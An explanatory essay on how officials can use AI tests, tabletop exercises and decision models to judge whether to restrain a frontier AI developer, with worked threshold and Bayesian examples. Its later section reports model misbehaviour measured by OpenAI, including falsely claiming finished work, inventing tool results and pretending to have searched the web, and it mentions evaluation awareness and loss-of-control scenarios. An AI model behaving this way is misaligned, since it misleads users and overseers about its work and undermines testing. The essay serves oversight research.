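# Using simulations to decide whether to act against a powerful AI developer

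## What is being decided and what counts as a simulation

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many researchers and some governments think that a future system could cause a catastrophe, for instance by attacking computer networks on its own or escaping its operators' control. If they are right, someone may have to restrain the company responsible before the catastrophe happens. An intervention is any step that restrains an AI developer against its will or plans, from a demand for information to forced closure. Nobody can observe a future harm, so people deciding whether to intervene rely partly on simulations: tests of the AI system in artificial settings, role-played crises, and computer models of how AI development will go.

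Waiting for harm would remove the doubt, but it might then be too late to matter. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 involves isolated incidents in real use, level 3 repeated incidents, and level 4 measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Acting before measurable harm therefore means acting at level 3 or below, on laboratory findings and scattered incidents.

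By November 2026 some people in AI safety had concluded that even this was too slow. They feared recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor without human help. The most aggressive forecasts put that point as early as the summer of 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this despair premature in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

Acting on a mistaken prediction also does harm. Hospitals, banks and drug researchers lose a tool they use, and a more careless competitor may take the lead. If officials close a company over a danger that never appears, people may ignore their next warning.

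### Who can intervene, and how far

Regulators usually start by asking for documents. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer of general-purpose AI for the technical documentation the Act requires it to draw up, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). The Commission's AI Office can then evaluate the model. It can request access through technical interfaces or to the source code, and a developer that refuses faces a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under *Article 93*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, the Commission may then request that the developer add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can request safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the Union as a whole. If the developer offers suitable commitments,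 the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Ministers and heads of government have blunter tools. They can stop buying from a developer, as President Trump did in February 2026 when he directed US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) traces that order to a dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, which shows that a state can use such tools for purposes other than preventing a disaster. Governments can also impose export controls. The US Commerce Department reportedly applied them to two Anthropic models for eighteen days in June 2026, and the company then disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

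In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, as a panel had recommended, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans lose control. The order would take effect at once, pending court review. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it when the danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state has no such power unless the legislature grants it.

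Courts act when someone brings a case. That same month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He asks for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Courts also undo interventions. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a government designation of Anthropic as a security risk, while an appeals court let another stand.

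The company's board of directors can refuse a release or replace the chief executive. Employees have less formal power, but they can object, resign or report what they know. A 2025 California law protects those who disclose significant health and safety risks from the most advanced models, according to the Governor of California (2025). Newsom's panel would extend this protection to contractors and former employees. A rival state has no legal authority over a foreign developer, so it can only bargain, withhold goods the developer needs, or turn to sabotage.

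The table orders the main steps roughly by severity.

| Step | What the developer loses | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Request for documents | Staff time and some secrecy | Little, though secrets stay disclosed |
| Outside evaluation of the model | Sole control over who examines it | Ending the access |
| Demand for safeguards | Money and speed | Lifting the demand |
| Suspension of a model | Revenue and part of its lead | Lifting the order; the lost months do not return |
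| Injunction | Freedom to continue a practice | A successful appeal or a new ruling |
| Emergency shutdown | All use of the model, at once | Lifting the order; customers may have left |
| Seizure by a state | Control of its computers, models or management | A handover, after the state may have copied everything |
| Sabotage by a state | Working equipment or data, without notice or hearing | Repair; the risk of retaliation remains |

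More severe actions are usually harder to reverse, but a two-month suspension seems mild and may still permanently give a competitor the lead in a close race. Inaction can also be irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone may have a copy and no order can recall every copy. This is a reason to intervene early with a light measure, provided that someone uses the time gained to learn more.

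### Four kinds of simulation

In a behavioural simulation, testers run the actual AI system in an artificial setting and observe what it does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version built at OpenAI. The researchers take real conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new, unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for particular kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. This replay of real material is a deployment simulation. A staged test instead puts the system in an invented situation where it could do harm, for example by giving it access to files it has been told not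 to touch. A behavioural simulation therefore needs the system and a set of situations, and it produces a record of conduct, often with a rate. One known difficulty is evaluation awareness, which is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested and which may change its behaviour.

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and others in an invented crisis, and facilitators decide the results of their actions. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants at RAND sat as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The input is a scenario and a group of people with some knowledge of the roles. The output is their decisions, their reasons, and usually a list of the information and resources they wished they had. Because the attack is part of the input, repeating the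 exercise would not show how likely such an attack is.

Researchers can also use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as the players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which eight "nation agents", each a language model given a written national identity and history, took part in a simulated 14-day crisis. It began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the agents responded to one another by choosing from 27 fixed options that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. The input is text describing the roles, the situation and the options, and the output is a log of choices. The simulation is easy to repeat many times with small changes, which is hardly possible with busy officials.

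A simulation in which a language model plays a human role is easy to confuse with a behavioural simulation, since an AI system acts in both. When a language model plays a president so that the researcher can learn about presidents, the model is a stand-in, and its behaviour needs to be checked against that of people in the same crisis. If the researcher wants to know how language models would themselves behave as advisers in a crisis, the same run is a behavioural simulation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which studies how advanced models reason in simulated nuclear crises, is partly a behavioural simulation.

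An outcome model is a set of equations or a computer program that calculates how events would unfold under stated assumptions. In an invented case, company A will finish a very powerful system in 12 months and company B in 18, and whoever finishes first deploys it. The chance that the deployment ends in catastrophe is 2% for A and 5% for B, because B is more careless. If a government suspends A for nine months, A finishes in month 21, B deploys first in month 18, and the risk rises from 2% to 5%. A three-month suspension leaves A ahead, and if A spends the time on safety work that halves the danger, the risk falls to 1%. The arithmetic behind this comparison is correct, but the dates, rules and probabilities are assumptions that someone has to defend.

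### What the AI would do, and how the world would go

People often conflate the question of what the AI system would do with the question of how the world would go with and without the intervention. Behavioural simulations are relevant to the first question, while tabletop exercises (with people or language models) and outcome models are mainly relevant to the second.

The invented case shows why a good answer to the first question does not settle the second, because a decision about A also depends on facts about B that no test of A can provide. Suppose a staged test shows that A's system is worse than anyone thought, and the estimate for A rises from 2% to 4%. The nine-month suspension would still make matters worse, because it would put B in front, and the estimate for B is 5%. If the test had raised A's estimate to 8%, the same suspension would help. B's system may also have the fault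 that the test found in A's, in which case 5% is too low and the comparison changes again.

A similar dispute is already under way. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said Bonta's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This objection has some force on the second question, because restraining one developer may do little if the others carry on with the same fault, though a ruling against one company might change how the rest behave. It is weaker as a defence against Bonta's claims, which concern OpenAI's own conduct and statements.

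### Possibility, forecast and conditional forecast

Some simulations explore. They show that a course of events hangs together and what people would need if it came about, with no claim about how likely it is. A forecast attaches a probability to an event, for example a 10% chance of a given harm before 2030. A conditional forecast attaches one to the event given a particular action, and a decision about an intervention needs at least two of these:

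benefit = P(harm if nobody intervenes) − P(harm if someone intervenes)

In the invented case, the three-month suspension gains one percentage point and the nine-month suspension loses three. An ordinary forecast of 2% doesn't show either change.

Readers easily mistake exploration for forecasting, especially when a scenario includes dates. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most mental work. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain in a footnote that the story shows roughly their single most likely course, but that their median date for AGI, with even odds of it arriving earlier or later, is somewhat later than the story's. Someone who reads the story's dates as their median forecast will expect AGI sooner than they do.

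Conditional forecasts can make suspending a developer look harmful even if every suspension helps. Governments are more likely to suspend a developer when the signs are already bad, so a forecaster may find more catastrophes in worlds with a suspension than in worlds without one. Similarly, people who travel by ambulance die sooner than people who travel by taxi because they are already sicker. A useful comparison holds the state of the world fixed and changes only the action.

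### Four ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a result that indicates danger where there is none, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. A missed alarm is a result that indicates safety where there is danger, as when the detector doesn't go off during a fire. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. It is also hard to tell afterward whether an intervention was needed, because the years after an order that prevented a catastrophe look much like the years after a false alarm.

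Tail risk is the chance of a very rare and very harmful event. If a flood comes on average once in 300 years, a householder has about a nine in ten chance of seeing thirty years without one, so thirty dry years are weak evidence about the flood risk. The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI systems. If a system does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. The stakes can still justify attention. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. But that probability might justify a demand for documents without settling whether a shutdown is justified.

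Model error is the possibility that the model or argument behind a probability is wrong. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge has a one in a million chance of collapsing this year. There is also a one in a thousand chance that she used the wrong formula, and in that case the chance of collapse is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Allowing for model error can also lower an estimate. If a calculation puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% and one of its assumptions may be false, the figure to act on could be much lower.

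## Setting out the decision before running a simulation

To decide whether to restrain a developer, officials need not only a probability of catastrophe but also a list of options and an estimate of each option's benefits and drawbacks. They can prepare most of this before anyone runs a simulation, and have good reasons to.

People tend to interpret results to fit what they already want. An official who opposes a suspension can dismiss an alarming result as a quirk of the test, and one who favours it can say that a reassuring test failed to detect the danger. This is harder if both agreed beforehand which result would change the decision. They may also discover that no result would change it, in which case they can skip the simulation.

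Decision-makers may still override accurate results because of other priorities, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. A written plan can't prevent this, but it lets outsiders see the override and ask for a reason. Outsiders can't rely on a common industry standard instead. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the field has not yet solved the problem of getting developers to apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for others to compare them.

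The plan should name the options, including doing nothing, and describe the harm precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it happened. It should also give the loss from the harm, the cost of each option, the share of the loss each option would avert, the current probability of the harm, the simulation result that would settle the decision, and a deadline. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests useful exercises for people who approve an AI system on the strength of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use. They identify which claims in the argument they could remove without changing their decision, and estimate the cost of declining or delaying. They also imagine that the decision has proved unsafe six months later and explain what they misjudged. Someone planning an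 intervention could likewise imagine that a suspension has proved needless and explain what they misjudged.

### The threshold probability

Let p be the probability that the harm occurs if nobody intervenes, L the loss if it does, e the share of that loss an intervention would avert, and C the cost of intervening. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Intervening has an expected loss of p × (1 − e) × L plus C, since society pays the cost whether or not the harm was coming. Intervening is therefore better when

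p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the threshold probability, above which the intervention does more expected good than doing nothing:

threshold = C / (e × L)

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this kind of reasoning to doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a version that matches the formula above. It divides the harm of treatment by the product of the loss from the disease and the share of that loss that treatment averts.

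Suppose a government is worried about one developer's next system and puts the probability of harm at 2%. The loss from that harm would be 100 units. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension | 1 | 20% | 1 / (0.2 × 100) = 5% |
| Permanent closure | 30 | 60% | 30 / (0.6 × 100) = 50% |

At 2%, the government should choose neither suspension nor closure, because suspension would avert 0.4 units of harm on average and cause 1, while closure would avert 1.2 and cause 30.

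Passing a threshold shows only that an option is better than doing nothing. At 60%, closure has an expected gain of 6 units, but suspension has an expected gain of 11. Closure becomes the better option only above 72.5%, where its extra protection outweighs its extra 29 units of cost.

The threshold depends heavily on e, which is often the hardest number to estimate. If a suspension averted 10% of the loss instead of 20%, the threshold would double to 10%. If the suspension handed the lead to a more careless competitor, e could be negative, and the suspension would not be justified at any probability.

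The threshold also depends on values. Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient give extra weight to harm from the treatment. A government might likewise think that a unit of harm from its own order is twice as bad as a unit of harm from inaction, which would make the threshold for suspension 10%. Two officials who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about the order, and a better simulation would not resolve their disagreement.

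Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, which can happen when doctors define a disease by the very event that the treatment should prevent. Officials can make a similar mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a dangerous fault, and a 10% chance that such a fault leads to the 100-unit harm. An analyst can multiply the probability of the fault (20%) by the average loss from a fault (10 units), or the probability of the harm (2%) by its full loss (100 units). Both give an expected loss of 2 units. Multiplying the 2% by the 10 units counts the 10% chance twice and gives 0.2 units, a tenth of the correct figure.

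### What one result changes

The government now runs a staged test. If the harm is coming, the test gives a positive result 80% of the time. If it is not, the test gives a false alarm 20% of the time. (Real rates would have to come from trials on systems whose faults the testers already know.)

Imagine 1,000 developers in this position. At 2%, 20 of them are heading for the harm and 980 are not. The test gives a positive result for 16 of the 20 and for 196 of the 980. That makes 212 positive results, of which 16, or about 7.5%, point to a real danger. Among the 788 negative results there are 4 dangerous developers, or about 0.5%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

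P(harm given a positive result) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 7.5%

A positive result therefore supports a suspension, which has a threshold of 5%, but is far too weak to support closure. A negative result supports taking no action against the developer.

An official who hears that the test detects danger 80% of the time may easily conclude that a positive result means an 80% chance of danger. Closure beats suspension above 72.5%, so the official would shut down a company when the evidence only warrants suspension. The real probability is much lower because harmless developers vastly outnumber dangerous ones before the test, and a fifth of the harmless ones test positive. For a positive result to raise the probability of danger from 2% to 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.6%.

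Even a correct probability isn't enough to decide whether to act. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* makes this point about patients. The probability after a test expresses how strongly the doctor should believe that the patient has the disease, but the doctor must still weigh the benefits and drawbacks of treating it.

### What the simulation is worth

The value of the simulation can be calculated from the same 1,000 developers. Suspending all 212 with a positive result causes 212 units of loss. The 16 dangerous ones would have caused 1,600 units of loss, and suspending them averts a fifth of that, or 320 units. The net gain is 108 units, or about 0.11 units per developer. This is the value of running the simulation, because without it the government would not have acted. If the simulation takes more than 0.11 units per developer in money, staff time and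 delay, the government should not run it.

Of these 212 suspensions, 196 would hit developers that were never going to cause the harm. The policy is still worthwhile, because a suspension does much less damage than the loss it is meant to prevent. But a government that follows it should expect most of the orders it has to defend to look needless in retrospect.

No simulation in this example could be worth more than 0.6 units. A perfect one would reveal the harm in the 2% of cases where it is coming, and the government would then close the developer for a net gain of 30 units. An expensive research programme to perfect the test might therefore not be worthwhile for this one decision, though it could be if the test were used for many decisions.

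A simulation is valuable here only if it might change the decision. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) applies the same logic to a marketing example, where information is worth nothing if the same action is best whatever the planner learns. Suppose the law allowed the government to close the developer but not to suspend it. A positive result would raise the probability to 7.5% and a negative one would lower it to 0.5%, both far below the 50% needed to justify closure. The government would leave the developer open either way, so the simulation would be worth nothing to it, even though it would be just as accurate as before.

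A test can also be useless because the starting probability is too low or too high for any result to change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should do nothing, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat at once, and a test makes sense only in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how to calculate both from the ordinary treatment threshold and the test's accuracy. For the suspension, the two thresholds would be about 1.3% and 17.4% if the test were free. If officials start at 1%, even a positive result leaves them below the 5% threshold for suspending. If they start at 25%, even a negative result leaves them above it, so they should suspend without testing. A test that costs something raises the lower threshold and reduces the upper one.

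The person who receives the result must also be able to use it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that evaluated its AI agents for five months. It received findings every two weeks but changed the system in use only three times. This suggests that the company was limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information, though it may instead have chosen to bundle many repairs into a few releases. A government's capacity to act could be limited in a similar way. If it has only an even chance of issuing an order in time after a positive result, the value of the simulation falls from 0.11 units to about 0.05.

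After a positive result, someone will probably suggest a second test. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first one's errors. A second positive result raises the probability from 7.5% to about 25%, and a negative one brings it back to 2%, which would call off the suspension. At that stage the second test is worth about 0.45 units, mainly because it spares many harmless developers. (After a negative first result it would be worth nothing, because even a positive second result would only bring the probability back to 2%.)

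Now suppose both tests use the same invented situation and the same automated grader. A harmless system that misread the situation the first time will probably misread it again. If the second test repeats the first result nine times out of ten, and is independent the rest of the time, two positive results raise the probability only to 8%. The second test is then worth about 0.05 units, a tenth as much as an independent test. Officials who got ten positive results from such tests and treated them as independent would be nearly certain the system was dangerous, even though a flaw in the grader might explain all ten. It's usually better to spend the money on a different kind of test, even a somewhat less accurate one.

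### Acting now or waiting

The government can often act in stages rather than make a single choice, and some steps are easier to reverse than others. Economists have studied this problem for companies deciding whether to build a factory they cannot later sell. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) summarises their conclusion that when an investment is irreversible and its payoff uncertain, a positive expected return is not generally enough to justify it, because the ability to wait has value. Committing now gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

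Suppose new evidence has raised the government's estimate to 80%. Closing the developer at once has an expected gain of 18 units, and a suspension alone has 15. A third option is to suspend now, run a new test with the same accuracy and independent errors, and close the developer only if the result is positive. A positive result, which has a 68% chance, would raise the estimate to about 94%. A negative one would lower it to 50%, and the government would then leave the suspension in place. If the suspension holds off the harm in the meantime, this plan has an expected gain of 20.2 units, 2.2 more than closing at once. The plan does better because the government avoids closing the developer in many cases where the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared.

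A small drop in the effectiveness of a later closure would remove the advantage of waiting. If the delay allowed the developer to copy its system abroad, so that a later closure averted 55% of the loss instead of 60%, the gain from waiting would drop to 17 units and immediate closure would be better. Delay can also hurt the original plan. If the first test took so long that a suspension afterwards averted less than about 13% of the loss, a positive result would no longer justify the suspension, and the delay would have made the test worthless.

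*Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites conditions for waiting to count as a real option: a credible right to act later, a limit to the possible loss, and a meaningful decision still to make. A government often fails to meet at least one of these. It may lack the legal power to order a suspension next year, or the developer may publish the model's weights in the meantime. If the risk is catastrophic, the loss from waiting may have no useful limit. In such cases, waiting for more evidence is a decision to accept the risk, and officials should compare it with the other options on that basis.

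*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which assesses possible crisis measures one by one, describes a similar tension. Using a measure early tends to be more effective and less costly, but using it later is easier to improvise. A government that wants to act early therefore has to prepare the staff and legal powers before it knows whether it will need them.

Timing matters within a pause, too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research to make its systems more capable. Later safety research may be more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date. But waiting leaves earlier systems unprotected, and a late pause cannot undo risks that people have already faced. A rival also limits how long the laboratory can take. In Gan's scenario, development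 would take 18 months at full speed and the rival needs about a year to catch up, so the laboratory has at most 30 months to finish before it loses its lead. Making the final system safe enough takes at least 17 of those months, even if all computing power goes to safety research. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the laboratory cannot both stay within the safety limit and keep its lead.

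In this scenario, a laboratory that did its safety research first would face an 8% chance of catastrophe, even if that research were barely productive enough for the plan to work, compared with 75% for a laboratory that went at full speed. Gan based these figures on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from data. They are a good reason to find out how productive safety research is, but a regulator can't conclude from them that a one-year pause will suffice.

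### When no probability is credible

The 2% probability in the worked example may be its weakest number. One adviser might estimate 0.1% and another 30%, and there are no past cases to show who is right. The thresholds still help, because officials can agree on a decision without agreeing on the exact probability. If all the advisers' estimates fall between 8% and 40%, the government should suspend the developer rather than close it. But if the estimates fall on both sides of the 5% threshold, the advisers will still disagree about what to do.

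Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that analysis based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty. He and colleagues at RAND developed an alternative called robust decision making. Analysts start with the options instead of a forecast. They run a computer model many times under different assumptions, look for the conditions in which each option does badly, and try to design options that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures.

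*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology, and a combination of both across 1,611 sets of assumptions. They found that the combination could beat the tax alone if buyers' preferences varied and either the technology got cheaper with scale or people could learn about it by adopting it. Policymakers could then investigate whether these conditions held, without needing a single forecast of the economy or the climate.

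In the worked example, a suspension beats doing nothing whenever p × e is greater than 1%. It does worse than doing nothing if the harm is very unlikely or, at any probability, if a competitor takes over the dangerous work. An analyst who noticed this might redesign the option, for instance as a one-month suspension that the government extends only if the main competitor also agrees to stop. Redesigning it could be more useful than spending another month arguing over whether p is 2% or 4%.

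A serious objection is that testing for robustness may bring back the probabilities it was meant to avoid. Suppose the suspension averts 20% of the loss and the analyst tries values of p spread evenly from 0 to 10%. The suspension beats doing nothing in half of these futures. If the analyst extends the range to 20%, it does so in three quarters of them. The suspension now looks more robust, although nothing about the developer has changed, because the analyst has in effect given more weight to high probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad think this concern may be answerable. They also ask why anyone should settle for an option that is good enough in many futures instead of looking for the best one. They suggest a defence that compares the method to approval voting, in which each voter endorses every acceptable candidate, with possible futures as the voters and options as the candidates.

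The objection is weaker if robust decision making is a working method for institutions rather than a definition of the right choice. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, discusses which of these it is. Robust decision making seems clearly useful for finding a plan's weaknesses, but when two plans have different weaknesses, the choice between them still depends largely on the people who set the ranges.

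Minimax regret is a more definite rule. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Maximin, another rule that needs no probabilities, selects the option with the best worst case. The table applies both rules to the worked example.

| Option | Total loss if the harm is coming | Total loss if it is not | Greatest regret |
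|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Temporary suspension | 81 | 1 | 11 |
| Permanent closure | 70 | 30 | 30 |

Minimax regret selects the suspension, which has a greatest regret of 11. Maximin selects closure, because its worst loss, 70, is the smallest. Expected value at a probability of 2% favours doing nothing. The three rules give different answers, so an official who says only that the decision should be "cautious" has not chosen between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar dispute among scholars. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, while Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case.

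Minimax regret is flawed because adding an option nobody would choose can change which option it selects. Suppose the state could also seize the company, at a cost of 40 units, and avert 95% of the loss. Seizure would reduce the total loss to 45 if the harm is coming, which raises the regret of every other option in that case. The greatest regret becomes 55 for doing nothing, 36 for suspension, 30 for closure and 40 for seizure. The rule rejects seizure but switches from suspension to closure, so an official who wanted closure could get it by proposing a harsher option. Worse, with seizure on the list, closure doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability of harm.

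The precautionary principle is the best-known of these approaches in law. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes two of its many versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

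Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, forbids both acting and not acting. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. Giving up nuclear power may mean burning more coal. The principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at one of the risks and ignore the other. Similarly, suspending an AI developer could prevent harm from a dangerous system but could also help a more careless competitor, so the strong principle gives no way to choose.

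Defenders reply that few people hold the version this objection attacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are usually far from equal. This reply is convincing for asbestos, where the burden of caution was small compared with the disease. It is less convincing when acting and not acting could both lead to the same catastrophe, as they could if restraining one company puts another in the lead.

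The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version, which uses maximin only under certain conditions. The threat must be realistic, and the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities and must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. That minimum must also be acceptable. In the worked example it isn't, because even closure could end in a loss of 70 units. Gardiner's version would fit a measure that reliably removed the danger with tolerable losses, but it gives little support to a drastic measure that might fail.

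Sunstein accepts the weaker versions of the precautionary principle and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. He considers it a truism that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have often used the lack of conclusive proof to argue against regulation. Under the weak principle, an official can't justify inaction against an AI developer merely by saying that nobody has proved the danger yet, but still has to decide which measure the available evidence can support.

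## Testing how the AI system itself behaves

Once officials have set out their options, they still need to estimate p, the probability of harm if nobody acts. That estimate depends partly on how the AI system behaves when people use it, which testers can investigate by running the system. Replaying ordinary use shows how often the system misbehaves day to day, and a staged test can reveal conduct that ordinary use might not show for years.

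### Replaying real conversations

In deployment simulation, OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations, and the new model writes the next reply in each, in a setting as close as possible to the real product. An automated auditor then searches the replies for kinds of misconduct that are not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any new kinds, settle the instructions that a grading model will follow for each kind, and count the cases to produce the forecasts. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations to see how far off the forecasts were. This last step is especially useful to outsiders because it makes a safety claim into a forecast that real conversations can show to be wrong.

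Williams and colleagues applied the method to four OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and others were misconduct by the model itself, such as claiming to have finished work it had not done. They compared the forecasts with two methods that need fewer resources. One uses adversarial prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other uses the previous model's rate of misbehaviour as the forecast for the new one.

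The simulation was good at predicting the direction of change. Where both methods applied and a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 (54%) for the adversarial prompts. But 13 cases is a small sample, and with smaller changes included, the lead was much smaller, at 20 of 27 (74%) against 16 (59%).

Across 60 combinations of a behaviour and a model, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This mainly shows that the method can tell common from rare misbehaviour. The real rates ranged from below 1 to above 300 per 100,000 replies, so forecasts could be wrong by a factor of two without lowering the correlation much.

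The simulation did less well against the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer to the actual rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Many behaviours hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change was nearly right for them. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer on 8. The table shows two of its better forecasts and two of its worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

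| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the replay environment and the real product. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed the problem they suspect was the main cause, but only a later forecast can show whether the fix worked.

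The audit step detected calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1, when the researchers later ran it on a simulated release of that model. OpenAI would therefore have learned of the behaviour before the real release if it had run the audit then. However, this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so the audit might do worse with something rarer or better hidden.

The timing of the forecasts also matters. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the method and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The first set did not clearly beat the adversarial prompts, since chance alone would produce an advantage at least that large about 13% of the time. For the second set, the figure was about 5% after the researchers corrected a mistake that had handicapped the adversarial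 prompts. They disclosed all this, but a company facing a possible suspension might disclose less. A regulator could require developers to file their forecasts and grading instructions before release, and have someone else score the forecasts.

### What outsiders can find out

Researchers without access to OpenAI's records can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

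Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. For misconduct such as deceiving the user, hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although this could be due to chance.

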